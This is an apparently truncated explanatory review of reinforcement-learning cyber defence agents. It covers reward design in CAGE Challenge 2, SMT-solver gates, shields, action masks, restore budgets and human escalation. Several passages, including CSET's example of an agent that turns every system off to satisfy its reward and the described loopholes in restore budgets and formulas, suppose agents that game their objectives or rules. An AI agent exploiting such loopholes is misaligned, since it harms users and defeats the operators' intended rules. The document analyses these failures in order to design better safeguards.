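# Ethical rules, explanations and human escalation in reinforcement-learning cyber defence agents

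## What a cyber defence agent learns, and where a rule can be placed

An autonomous cyber defence agent is a program that monitors a computer network for intruders and acts against them without waiting for a person to assign each task. It might search a machine for malicious files, set up a fake service as a trap, or wipe a machine and reinstall it from a clean copy. Most artificial intelligence in network security only raises an alarm, and a human analyst decides what to do about it. A review of literature up to 2023 by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute in London found about five times as many applications in detection as in response.

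The argument for automating the response to cyberattacks is speed. CSET's example is HermeticWiper, malware that Russia launched against Ukrainian organisations on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed it within hours, yet it was still disabling computers in Ukraine a month into the war. Software that acts within seconds might have saved some of them, but it could also do damage as quickly, for instance by shutting out people who need the network. Some researchers therefore try to bind such agents to explicit rules, obtain explanations from them and route hard decisions to humans.

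The idea took its current form in a NATO research group that began work in 2016. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018) described the group's design in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*. This release, dated September 2019, is a major revision of the first, which dates from 2018. They had in mind a military vehicle or drone with no security expert on board and a radio link jammed by the enemy, so software has to find and destroy malware alone. The design has five functions: sensing the state of the system, planning and selecting actions, executing them, collaborating with other agents or people, and learning.

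Kott and colleagues had already required much of what later researchers tried to encode. The agent may delete or quarantine software only under rules of engagement, and only on the computer where it resides. It must have a way to weigh the risk of a destructive action against the benefit. When communications permit, a human controller must be able to observe, direct and modify its actions, and on request it must report data that lets the controller judge how far to trust it. Kott and colleagues admitted that an agent might still break a friendly computer or corrupt its data, but argued that on a battlefield this risk must be balanced against the deaths an undefended system could cause. That argument is weaker for office and factory networks, which most later experiments simulate.

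The AICA group did not settle how the agent should learn. The options they sketched included case-based reasoning, which reuses records of earlier incidents, and a neural network that estimates the reward of the next action. The neural network option is a form of reinforcement learning, which has since become the leading approach.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For a network defender, the *state* is the true condition of the whole network at one moment, including which machines are running, what software is on them, and which of them the attacker controls. The agent sees only part of the state, through an *observation* made up of alerts and scan results that may be incomplete or wrong. It then takes an *action*, such as scanning a machine, and receives a *reward*, a number that a program computes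 from what happened. The agent's *policy* gives the probability that it will choose each action in each situation. In most current agents, the policy is a neural network that turns the numbers in the observation into these probabilities.

Training starts from a nearly random policy. The agent plays through thousands of simulated attacks, and the learning algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Many cyber defence agents use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in a single update. At first, the agent reinstalls a compromised machine only by chance, without having been told that this removes an intruder. The penalties then stop, so the algorithm makes reinstalling more likely.

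Board games gave RL its best-known successes, but a Go board shows both players everything. In a network, information can be hidden, and an attacker can plant false information. The mathematical model for acting under these conditions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, write it for a network defender as

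⟨ S, A, T, O, r, b₀ ⟩

Here S is the set of possible network states and A the set of defensive actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the network moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. O(o | s, a) is the probability that the agent then receives observation o, and r(s, a) is the reward. The initial belief, b₀, gives the probability of each state the network might start in. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Mujtaba and colleagues include the attacker's moves in T instead of giving the attacker its own symbol, so from the defender's side an intrusion is one of the ways the network can change state.

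Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Mujtaba and colleagues set γ to 0.99.

Training optimises only r. CSET points out that an agent rewarded for keeping malware off all systems may learn to turn all the systems off, which fully satisfies that reward. A rule about users, privacy or human authority has no effect in training unless somebody builds it into one of the terms above or places it around the agent.

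### CAGE Challenge 2

Much of the research on RL defenders uses the same simulator, CybORG, and the same small scenario, CAGE Challenge 2. The challenge began as a public contest that Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DST) ran from 1 April to 11 July 2022. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of it. Participants submitted eighteen agents, and the organisers were able to evaluate sixteen.

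CybORG runs the scenario as a simulation, which *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) defines as code stepping through a finite set of states, whereas an emulated network consists of virtual machines. Whether an agent trained in simulation keeps its skill on an emulated or real network is a separate question.

The simulated network supports a factory and has three subnets, or sections. The first holds user computers, none of them critical. The second holds the servers that support those users and the machine from which the defender works. The third holds three operational hosts and the operational server, and the factory needs all four to keep running. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) lists thirteen machines: five user computers, three enterprise servers, the defender's machine and the four operational machines.

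Researchers name the agents by colour, as in military exercises. The red agent attacks and the blue agent defends. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), a study of generalisation in trained defenders, a green agent simulates the activity of ordinary users and so generates false positives, which are harmless events that look like attacks to the defender.

Red begins every episode with root access, meaning complete control, on one user computer called User 0, and blue can never evict it from there. To do real harm it must work through a chain of five steps:

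1. discover which machines exist on a subnet;
2. discover which services a machine runs;
3. exploit a vulnerability in one of those services to get onto the machine;
4. escalate its privileges to root access;
5. run the "impact" action, which disrupts operations.

Red follows a script. One version, B-line, is given the layout in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Another, Meander, starts with no knowledge of the network and tries to take over every machine on a subnet before moving to the next. A third, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether a defender can recognise that there is no threat.

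Blue takes one action per step. *Monitor* sweeps the whole network, and *Analyse* examines one machine closely. Eight kinds of *Decoy* place a fake service on a machine to slow red down. *Remove* clears an intruder from a machine if the intruder does not yet have root access. *Restore* returns a machine to a clean state, even if the intruder has root access. Blue can also do nothing. Kiely and colleagues count 145 possible actions, because eleven of these can each target any of thirteen machines, and the other two, *Monitor* and doing nothing, need no target. CSET counts 158, and one more action per machine would explain the difference.

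The difference between Remove and Restore matters for any rule about disruption. Once red has exploited a machine, its attempt to escalate to root never fails. Remove, the gentler action, therefore works only between the exploit and the escalation, and sometimes there is no such interval because an exploit has a small chance of giving red root access directly. If blue hesitates or waits for somebody's permission, the disruptive action, Restore, may be the only option left.

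### What one step costs

After every step, the simulator computes blue's reward:

reward = −0.1 × (compromised hosts − 1) − compromised servers − restore − 10 × impact

"Compromised" means red has root access. The "− 1" in the brackets cancels User 0, which blue cannot win back. The restore term is 1 if blue ran Restore in that step and 0 otherwise, and the impact term is 1 if red disrupted the operational server. The best possible reward is zero.

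Suppose that red holds User 0, two other user computers and one enterprise server, and that blue spends the step restoring a second enterprise server. Red has not reached the operational server. The reward is

−0.1 × (3 − 1) − 1 − 1 − 10 × 0 = −2.2

If red had also held the operational server and run its impact action in the same step, the penalty would have included 2 points for the servers and 10 for the impact, for a total of −13.2. A single successful impact can lose a good defender nearly as many points as everything else in the episode. One of the strongest contest entries lost about 13.8 points over a 100-step episode against B-line, and about 16.6 against Meander.

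The formula also sets the relative penalties for different outcomes, which amounts to a policy on whose trouble counts. Restoring a machine carries the same penalty as leaving a server compromised for one step, or a user's computer for ten. If a compromised user computer gave the attacker no route to other machines, an agent that maximised this reward would leave it compromised whenever fewer than ten steps remained. In practice attackers can reach the servers through user computers, so agents do have reason to defend them, but mainly to protect the servers and hardly at all for the users' sake.

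The formula does not include green. The only penalty for disturbing legitimate users is the flat one point for a restore, which Mujtaba and colleagues interpret as one step of service disruption. The penalty is the same for an idle desktop as for a server that everyone is using. If a false alarm leads blue to wipe a machine while somebody is working on it, blue loses one point, while Analyse carries no penalty.

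Even this small set of incentives did not work exactly as written. Emerson and colleagues found bugs in the original code and published a corrected version. In the original, only some kinds of exploit reliably trigger the penalty for a compromised machine, and on some hosts blue's observations often fail to show that red has broken in. Agents trained on it may therefore have learned from a slightly different reward than the one their designers had read about. The same could happen to a rule that is placed only in the reward.

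### Rules that could bind a defender

Security specialists usually say that a defender protects three properties, *confidentiality*, *integrity* and *availability* (CIA). An intruder breaches confidentiality by reading sensitive data, integrity by altering data, and availability by stopping a service that legitimate users need. These properties can conflict. Mujtaba and colleagues give the case of an agent that risks a data leak by leaving a compromised machine running to avoid interrupting its users. An agent that isolates machines aggressively has the opposite fault, because it interrupts users to avoid a leak.

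CIA describes systems and data, and a rule that protects a system may not protect anyone in particular. An *operational rule* keeps the organisation's work going, while an *ethical rule* is an explicit limit meant to protect people, such as users, outsiders or those whose data the network holds. The two can look identical in code. "Never restore the operational server during a shift" protects a factory's output and "never restore the server that handles emergency calls" protects the callers, but both forbid one action on one machine. They differ in who may waive them. A factory owner can reasonably trade some output for better security, but has far less right to trade away a stranger's safety. A points penalty therefore suits many operational rules but fits some ethical ones badly. Most published designs encode operational rules, including several presented as work on alignment or ethics.

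A limit on disruption to legitimate users is the closest to existing practice of the ethical rules a defender might plausibly follow, and the restore penalty is a crude version of it. A rule protecting private data is further from existing practice. On a real network, examining a machine closely can mean reading somebody's files and messages, so a privacy rule would have to restrict how much the agent looks at as well as what it does afterwards. Such a rule has nothing to apply to in CAGE Challenge 2, where inspection carries no penalty and the scenario doesn't model users' private data.

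A rule against harming third parties comes from an older argument about "hacking back", or attacking the computer from which an attack seems to come. Denning and Strawser, in *Active Cyber Defense*, note that this computer may belong to an innocent party and have been taken over by the attacker. Herpig (2023), in *Active Cyber Defense*, proposes a norm that governments keep defensive measures as limited as possible and avoid targeting third parties, especially supply chains and critical infrastructure. The Blue agent in CAGE Challenge 2 needs no training to avoid targeting third parties, because all its actions target machines inside its own network.

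The remaining rule reserves serious decisions for people. CSET's examples of risky actions are temporarily stopping a service and permanently wiping a user's computer. An agent that needs approval at every step loses its speed advantage, so the survey suggests graded levels of autonomy, like those for self-driving cars, based on how complex an action is and how bad an error would be. It also notes that human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without approval either.

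The boldest attempt at a general code is *It's Time to Take Seriously the Machine Ethics of Autonomous and AI Cyber Systems*, an opinion article by Michael Hanna, a US Navy information warfare officer, for AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. An advisory board to the Pentagon had just approved five principles for people who build and use military AI. Hanna asked what rules the systems themselves should follow, and adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. His agent must not let any human come to harm through its action or inaction. Below that, in descending priority, it must obey orders, protect all critical services and protect its own existence. A fifth law forbids harm to humanity. Asimov ranked the equivalent law above all the others, but Hanna does not say where his ranks.

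Hanna offered these laws to provoke discussion, and he himself raised the hardest case, in which an agent has to weigh a single life against a critical service. As a specification, the laws fail before that dilemma arises, because an agent can follow a rule only if the rule's terms correspond to something that it, or a program checking it, can measure. CSET describes what a CAGE Challenge 2 agent observes as 62 values, which represent each computer as a black box in one of a few clean or infected conditions. None of these values indicates whether a person depends on the computer. Of Hanna's five laws, only the protection of critical services, the most operational of them, comes close to being measurable.

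### Where a rule can sit

Once a designer has a rule in measurable terms, there are four places to put it.

- In the allowed actions, the designer removes whatever the rule forbids from the agent's choices, which makes the rule a hard constraint.
- In the training objective, the designer adds bonuses or penalties to the reward so that the agent learns to avoid the forbidden behaviour (reward shaping).
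- In the trained policy, the operator changes the action probabilities of a finished agent while it is in use, without retraining it (policy shaping).
- At a gate before execution, a separate program, which may use a logic solver, checks the chosen action and then passes it, blocks it, or suspends it until a human decides (escalation).

The CAGE Challenge 2 numbers show the consequences of this choice fairly clearly. Suppose the rule is "do not restore a machine while someone is working on it", the agent can tell when a machine is in use, and red has root access on such a machine. A hard constraint prevents the agent from using Restore, and Remove does not work against root access, so red stays until the user logs off. If red learned of the rule, it would have good reason to target machines that are in use.

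A penalty discourages an action but still allows it. Suppose the designer deducts 5 points for interrupting a user, in addition to the usual 1 point for a restore. The agent should then interrupt the user whenever it expects the restore to prevent a loss of more than 6 points, and a single impact on the operational server loses it 10. This may be exactly right for an operational rule. A designer who wants the rule to hold without exception would have to set the penalty higher than anything else the agent could lose in an episode. Even then, the agent might break the rule, because training only makes the forbidden action less likely.

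Changing a trained agent's action probabilities also only discourages a forbidden action, unless the operator sets that action's probability to zero. The method lets the operator adjust the agent when priorities shift during an incident. However, the agent was not trained with the altered behaviour, so its other choices may no longer fit with it.

The gate gives the firmest control over individual actions and allows human judgement, but it takes time. If red already controls the operational server, each step spent waiting for an answer can lose 11 points, 10 for the impact and 1 for the compromised server. A gate also checks one action at a time. It can block a particular restore quite reliably, but it would need a record of past actions to detect that an agent had interrupted the same person nine times that morning.

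### Kinds of explanation

A person who has to approve or review an action needs to know why the agent chose it. The CAGE Challenge 2 winner had only 20,938 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), compared with 8.2 million in the Go program AlphaGo, but nobody can tell why it chose an action by reading them. CSET also warns that RL agents may adopt strategies that humans do not understand.

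One remedy is to use a policy that people can follow directly, such as a short decision tree, so that the path through the tree is itself the explanation. The alternative is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a decision produced after training by a method that does not change the agent. The main kinds are these:

- *Feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to the decision, for example that an alert on one enterprise server weighed most heavily in the choice to restore it.
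- A *counterfactual explanation* gives a small change in the observation that would have led to a different action.
- A *surrogate model* is a simpler model, often a decision tree or a set of rules, which a developer trains to imitate the agent and then reads in its place.
- A *verbal explanation* puts the grounds for an action into ordinary sentences, either from a template or with a language model.

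Any post-hoc method can give a clear explanation that misdescribes the agent. A surrogate may agree with the agent in most situations but differ in the rare one that an investigator cares about. Even an accurate explanation may be incomplete. If the green agent's harmless activity triggers an alert and blue restores the machine, feature attribution can correctly identify the alert as the reason for the restore, but the analyst still has to find out whether there was an intruder.

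## Rules checked by a logic solver before the agent acts

A gate that checks each action before execution can also help train the agent if the agent learns from the result of every check. Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021) proposed such a design, called CSRL, in *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*. They designed it for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment such as an electricity grid, and a bad defensive action can do physical damage.

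The tested rules are all operational. They limit the energy that monitoring uses, set a minimum amount of monitoring for each device, and cap the loss from wiping healthy devices.

### Satisfiability modulo theories

CSRL's checking program is a solver for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT). A logical formula joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not", and it is satisfiable if some combination of true and false values makes it true. SMT extends this to statements about numbers and other data, and the "theories" are the rules for reasoning about that data, such as the rules of arithmetic.

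Suppose that a device has three detectors, which use 4, 3 and 2 units of energy. The budget is 6 units and at least two detectors must run. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 1 for a detector that is on and 0 for one that is off, the formula is

(4d₁ + 3d₂ + 2d₃ ≤ 6) ∧ (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ ≥ 2)

where ∧ means "and". It is satisfiable, because the second and third detectors together use 5 units. If the rule required all three detectors, they would use 9 units and the formula would be unsatisfiable. That answer is stronger than a failed search, because the solver has ruled out every combination.

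Many SMT solvers alternate between two procedures. The first treats each numerical statement as a true-or-false symbol and finds truth values that satisfy the formula. The second checks whether arithmetic allows those truth values together. If it doesn't, the solver adds a condition to the formula that rules out that combination and returns to the first procedure.

### From proposal to penalty

In CSRL, each time step runs as follows:

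1. The agent sorts its observations into one of 20 states. Eighteen of them combine a rough level of infection with a rough level of monitoring, and the other two end the episode.
2. The policy, which the agent trains with PPO, proposes an action.
3. The solver searches for a way to carry out the action that satisfies every rule in a first set.
4. If there is none, the agent does not execute the action. The policy receives a penalty, updates at once and proposes another action within the same time step.
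5. If there is one, the agent executes the action and the attacker makes its own move, either in response or at the same time.
6. A second check compares the results with a second set of rules. A violation brings a penalty, and otherwise the agent receives its ordinary reward.

The second set is for rules that depend on effects nobody can calculate in advance, and for rules that would take too long to check beforehand.

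Step 3 needs a solver because the agent's actions are vague. The agent can wipe and reinstall ("reimage") devices whose risk score is above a threshold, raise or lower that threshold by a small, medium or large amount, change the share of detectors that are on in the same way, or do nothing. "Slightly more detectors" does not specify which ones, so the solver looks for a selection that stays within the energy budget and leaves enough detectors running on every device. If the action were fully specified and the facts were known, a few lines of ordinary code would do the same job.

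Dutta and colleagues kept the solver separate from the optimiser instead of building the rules into the learning algorithm, because a long list of explicit constraints makes it harder for training to settle on a good policy and may take too much computation for a defender working in real time. Because their optimiser handles only rewards and penalties, an operator can change a rule without redesigning the learning algorithm. The gate applies the new rule immediately, even while the policy is still proposing actions that the rule forbids. The drawback is that a penalty can reflect how severe a violation was, but not which rule the action broke or which similar action would have passed.

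The design also lets the agent add its own rules. If cutting a particular connection repeatedly causes an intolerable business loss, the agent adds a rule to leave that connection alone. It can learn such a rule only after the damage has happened several times. The harm must also show up in the reward, so an agent trained on business losses would not infer a rule to protect outsiders.

### One rule traced through the check

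Take the rule "never isolate the last working authentication server" on a network with two such servers, A and B. If staff can reach neither, nobody can log in. Let up_A mean that server A is working and connected, and cut_A that the proposed action isolates it. The rule becomes

(cut_A ∧ up_A → up_B ∧ ¬cut_B) ∧ (cut_B ∧ up_B → up_A ∧ ¬cut_A)

where → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". Dutta and colleagues did not test this rule, but their first check could handle it.

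Suppose an intruder has taken over A while B is down for maintenance, and the agent proposes to isolate A. Both cut_A and up_A are true, so the first half of the formula requires B to be up. B is down, so the formula is false and the gate blocks the action. The policy receives a penalty and the agent proposes something else, perhaps bringing B back. Once B is running, the gate allows the agent to isolate A, but until then the rule leaves the intruder in control of A.

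The check depends on the values of up_A and up_B. If B answers network probes but rejects every login because a certificate has expired, the monitoring software may report it as up, and the agent can then lock everybody out without violating the formula. The formula's wording also has gaps. Blocking all traffic to B's subnet makes B as unreachable as isolating it would, but cut_B stays false. The rule also allows the agent to isolate B while A is healthy, even though the attacker can take A down on the next move.

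### What the CSRL test measured

Dutta and colleagues simulated two networks, with 100 and 200 devices, in episodes of 1,000 time steps. They used three attackers. The naive attacker spreads from N infected devices chosen at random. The stealthy attacker starts from half as many, but chooses them strategically and generates lower risk scores. The aggressive attacker is also stealthy, but spreads from all N. An attacker wins by holding at least half of the devices. The agent loses points for each device it reimages, with an extra penalty if the device was healthy. It also gets a bonus for evicting the attacker and loses points if the attacker wins.

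For each attacker on each network, the agent passed 80% of the highest reward reached in that pairing within 110 episodes. This measures how fast the agent learned, not how close it came to the best possible defence. After training, the attacker won in well under 1% of cases. The agent usually ended an attack within 100 time steps, although some attacks by the naive attacker on the larger network lasted up to 175.

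The first check raised the mean reward by 17% to 70% compared with the same agent without it. The gain was smallest against the naive attacker on the larger network and largest against the stealthy one. This is evidence that checking helps, but not that an SMT solver works better than a simpler filter. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts, because an agent with the check can replace a bad proposal within the same time step. Dutta and colleagues did not report how many violations the check prevented, which would be more useful than the reward to readers concerned with the rules themselves.

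Their conclusion that the design guarantees that the agent satisfies all requirements is too strong. The first check can enforce a rule whose terms are known in advance, but the second only detects a violation that has already happened. The cap on losses from reimaging healthy devices, the tested rule that comes closest to protecting users, falls under the second check because the agent can't be certain whether a device was infected until after reimaging it.

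### Shields that look ahead

CSRL's first check considers one action at a time, so it cannot prevent the failure in which the agent isolates B and the attacker then takes down A. Research on *shields* offers a way to prevent such failures. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. When the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, the shield can be an *action mask*, which marks each action as allowed or forbidden.

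*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally defines a shield ∇ that specifies a set of permitted actions, ∇(s), for each state s. If the policy's choice π(s) is in that set, the agent carries it out. If not, the agent takes a permitted action instead, in this implementation the one with the highest estimated value. According to the textbook, this substitution can mislead training. The learning algorithm should attribute the result to the action the agent carried out, since otherwise the forbidden action gets credit for the result of its safe replacement.

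Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, applied the idea to network defence. They treated it as a game in which attacker and defender take turns on a network of five machines: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The defender must keep two operational rules at all times:

□ ¬(database bad ∧ backup bad) ∧ □ (active machines ≥ 3)

The symbol □ means "always". "Bad" covers a machine that the attacker has compromised, whether or not the defender has noticed, or has destroyed.

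Their algorithm starts with the set of positions that already break a rule and works backwards. It adds each position from which the attacker has at least one move into the set, and each position from which all of the defender's moves lead into it. It repeats this step until no positions are left to add. The defender can keep the rules indefinitely from any remaining position, and the shield permits only moves that stay among those positions.

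Suppose the attacker holds the database and can spread from it to the backup. No rule is broken yet, so a check of only the present position would let the defender scan the workstation. The shield blocks that action because the attacker could break the first rule on the next move. The defender has to isolate the database or the backup this turn.

Even this small network has 150,000 positions when each position includes whose turn it is and how close each side is to its limits. Of these, 100,000 already break a rule, and the attacker can force a violation from another 26,270. The starting position is among the remaining 23,730, which proves that the defender can avoid a violation against any attacker that uses its "destroy" action no more than twice. A CAGE-style contest cannot prove this, because a defender that beats one scripted attacker may still lose to another. On average, the shield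 allowed the defender 72% of its actions.

A defender can follow the rules and still protect the network very poorly. Hsain and Almuhammadi trained an attacker and a defender against each other inside the shield, on several versions of the network. The defender kept an average of 22.7% of machines clean when almost every machine could reach every other, and 80.7% in a version without a forgotten VPN connection from the gateway to the workstation. The shield enforced the rules at every step in both versions.

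The formula itself allows worse outcomes, because it counts a compromised machine as active and does not count an isolated one as bad. If the attacker held the gateway, the web server and the workstation, and the defender had isolated both the database and the backup, nobody could use the data, but the solver would find no violation of either rule.

The method needs a complete view of the network and actions whose results are certain, and a real defender has neither. The number of positions also grows quickly with the size of the network, and the same encoding would produce about 59 billion for the thirteen machines of CAGE Challenge 2. Hsain and Almuhammadi present the method as a way to compare network designs before deployment, which seems the right use for it.

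### Masks and budgets in larger simulations

Researchers have so far had to give up the proof for networks that are larger and less visible to the agents. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) uses CAGE Challenge 4, a later scenario in which five blue agents each see part of a nine-subnet network. In the published contest results that Silva cites, the best entry built from hand-written rules averaged −113 points and the best learned entry averaged −193. Silva attributes the difference partly to practices in the rules that the learned agents never acquired, such as restoring machines selectively.

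Silva expressed some of that discipline as three budgets for each 500-step episode: 50 restores, 20 firewall changes and 10 restores without visible evidence of an attack. A mask removes invalid actions. During training, the penalty for each kind of action rises while the agents are over its budget and falls while they are under it, and a fallback takes over once a budget runs out.

Every method without these constraints broke the restore budget in every test episode, averaging between 311 and 430 restores, which is not very surprising because nothing in their training referred to a budget. Adding the constraints to one of these methods cut its violations from 100% of episodes to 0.3%, and its average from 355 restores to 15.5. A more elaborate version, which also estimates the attacker's behaviour and the risk of unusually bad episodes, broke the budget in 13.8% of episodes. It averaged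 48.2 restores, just under the limit, which left little room for a bad episode. Silva claims no formal guarantee and presents the budgets as test values that each organisation would replace with its own.

The budget for unjustified restores has a loophole. A restore counts as unjustified only if the agent sees no alert on any machine it watches, so after a real alert on one machine, the agent could wipe a healthy one in the same subnet without adding to the count. To spare users needless disruption, the rule would have to require evidence from the machine being restored.

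Reward is a poor guide to whether an agent follows its rules, both in network defence and elsewhere. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents that cross a grid containing lava. The agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. With a shield applied as a mask at every training step, the agent earned a high reward early on and broke the rule only a few times.

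*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) recommends masking invalid actions so that agents do not waste training time on choices that have no effect, and suggests deriving the mask from each action's preconditions. The same code could enforce an ethical rule by masking forbidden actions, but unlike masking invalid ones, this would take away actions that might have worked.

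A mask is easier to trust when its rule refers to something the system itself records. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent for security operations centres, the teams that investigate alerts. Its mask prevents the agent from issuing a final verdict until it has gathered corroborating evidence from at least two distinct sources. The software can count sources without having to infer what the attacker has done. Checking whether the sources are independent is harder, and two tools that read the same falsified log would satisfy the rule.

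### A rule that needs judgement

Each of these rules specifies a count or a condition that a program can test, but many ethical rules do not. In the law of armed conflict, for example, the principle of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. No formula defines "excessive", so a solver cannot check this rule until somebody supplies one.

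Clara Maathuis, of the Open University of the Netherlands, tried to train agents to judge proportionality from expert rules, for military operations in general rather than network defence. *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* describes each planned attack by four values. Injury to civilians, civilian deaths and military advantage are each low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is present or absent, which gives 54 possible scenarios. The agent labels each attack "proportional" or "disproportional" and receives 10 points if the label matches the expert rule, or loses 10 if it does not.

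She compared PPO with SARSA, an older algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated value of each answer in each scenario. SARSA updates each entry using the reward and the estimated value of the next answer it gives. In one version of the task, injury meant only physical injury, and in the other it included psychological harm.

| Algorithm | Accuracy, physical harm only | Accuracy, psychological harm included | Episodes until reward levelled off |
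|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | 44% | 41% | about 100 and 200 |
| PPO | 100% | 100% | about 600 and 800 |

Maathuis attributes SARSA's errors to too little exploration and to its reliance on its own early estimates. However, SARSA was right 44% of the time, which is worse than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. An agent with that accuracy should lose points on average, yet SARSA's reward levelled off at about +48 per episode. The low accuracy may therefore come from a fault in the implementation or the evaluation, so it is weak evidence against the algorithm.

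PPO's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the agent trains on the same 54 scenarios that it faces in the test. A 54-row table would give the same answers without training, and a solver could enforce that table as a hard constraint. Learning would be useful if the agent could judge scenarios that the experts had not covered, but the experiment includes none. Maathuis raises the possibility of overfitting, where a model fits its training cases without learning anything that applies to others, and suggests adding more variables and data.

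In a companion paper, *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, 20 of the 54 scenarios are disproportional under the expert rule when only physical harm counts, and 22 are when psychological harm is included. Q-learning, a close relative of SARSA, reproduced both sets of verdicts without error. The expert rule already specified whether trauma counts as harm and how much of it makes an attack excessive. Somebody would still have to decide whether the expected injuries in each real attack were "medium" or "high".

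## Harm to users as a cost in the agent's objective

The harm of interrupting people is usually a matter of degree. One restore may lose somebody ten minutes' work, while fifty in a day could stop an office from functioning. Few organisations would ban restores outright, so designers usually leave the action available and include the harm in the agent's training objective. They can subtract a fixed penalty for each harmful action, limit the total harm and let training find the penalty, or score security and service to users separately and choose a balance between them. The published versions encode operational rules that protect the availability of machines and services, so people benefit only as far as they depend on these.

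### A fixed price for a restore

CAGE Challenge 2 deducts a fixed 1 point for each restore. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, explain this as a penalty for disrupting ordinary users.

Let p be the penalty for restoring a machine and c the penalty for each step that it stays compromised. If the intruder could not spread and would otherwise stay for n steps, restoring the machine improves the agent's score only when n × c is greater than p. For a workstation, c is 0.1, so when p is 1, the intruder would have to stay for more than ten steps. An eight-step stay loses the agent 0.8 points, which is less than the restore would. A thirty-step stay loses it 3 points, so restoring the machine saves 2. For a server, c is 1, so with the same p, restoring improves the score if the intruder would stay for more than one step.

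Changing the price changes whom the agent disrupts:

| Price of a restore | Workstation: restore if red would stay more than | Server: restore if red would stay more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 steps | 0.2 steps, so always |
| 1 | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 5 | 50 steps | 5 steps |
| 20 | 200 steps, so never in a 100-step episode | 20 steps |

With a penalty of 0.2, the agent wipes almost any machine the attacker touches, and much of the disruption falls on workstation users. With a penalty of 20, it never interrupts these users to restore their own machines, and the only people it still interrupts are those who use the servers. The higher penalty therefore spares workstation users disruption by the defender, but it leaves their machines under the attacker's control.

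The penalty could instead depend on how many people a restore interrupts. At 0.5 points per person, the agent would lose 0.5 points for restoring a workstation with one user and 20 for restoring a server with forty. It would then restore the workstation after five steps and the server only after twenty, which reverses the order in the table. In the actual game red does spread, so restoring a workstation early can be worth much more than this arithmetic suggests, and the agent has to learn how much.

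The price can also apply to the effect on users instead of the action. The training platform in *CSLE* (2026) uses an objective that, in simplified form, is

J = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ Σᵢ (η uᵢ,ₜ − cᵢ,ₜ)

Here uᵢ,ₜ is how useful machine i is to the network's clients at time t, cᵢ,ₜ is the cost of intrusion on that machine at that time, including the cost of the defender's own actions, and η is the weight that someone has to choose for usefulness. Taking down a busy service lowers u a lot, while wiping an idle machine lowers it little or not at all.

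The scale of the penalties can affect training even when the trade-offs between them stay the same. In their 2023 study, Bates and colleagues retrained the winning CAGE Challenge 2 agent with all penalties divided by ten, all penalties multiplied by ten, and only the larger penalties multiplied by ten. They trained fifteen agents on each version and scored them all on the original reward. Against the B-line attacker, every version lost about 16 points per 100-step episode. Against Meander, the original version lost 17.0 points and the version with all penalties divided by ten lost 43.7. Dividing every penalty by ten still makes the penalty for one restore equal to that for ten steps of a compromised workstation, so the extra loss must come from the training process. The version with only the larger penalties multiplied lost a similar amount, 42.2 points. The study does not report how often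 the agents restored machines, so it is not evidence about how the penalties affected users.

### A limit in place of a price

A manager may find it hard to express an interruption in points, but can probably say how many interruptions a day the staff will tolerate. A *constrained Markov decision process* takes a limit of this kind as part of the problem:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total harm, such as the number of restores per episode, and d is the limit. The usual way to train for this is to fold the limit into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

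L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is a price per unit of harm. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. In his work on CAGE Challenge 4, Silva adjusts it after each batch of episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.01 × (average harm − d))

The designer sets a limit of 50 restores per episode, and training finds the penalty per restore that meets it. If an agent initially averages 355 restores, the first adjustment raises the penalty by 3.05. If it later averages 15.5, each adjustment lowers the penalty by about 0.35 until the penalty reaches zero or the agent starts restoring more again.

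The limit applies to the average across episodes, though. An agent that made 20 restores in half its episodes and 80 in the other half would satisfy a limit of 50, so Silva also counts the episodes that exceed it.

A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. Fifty restores use up the same amount of the budget whether they interrupt fifty people once each or one person fifty times. A limit per person would prevent the second case, but it would need a separate multiplier for each person and a record of who uses which machine.

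### Objectives kept apart

Designers who set a penalty or a limit on harm to users choose the balance between security and service before they train the agent. Multi-objective reinforcement learning lets them postpone that choice by giving the agent a separate reward for each objective.

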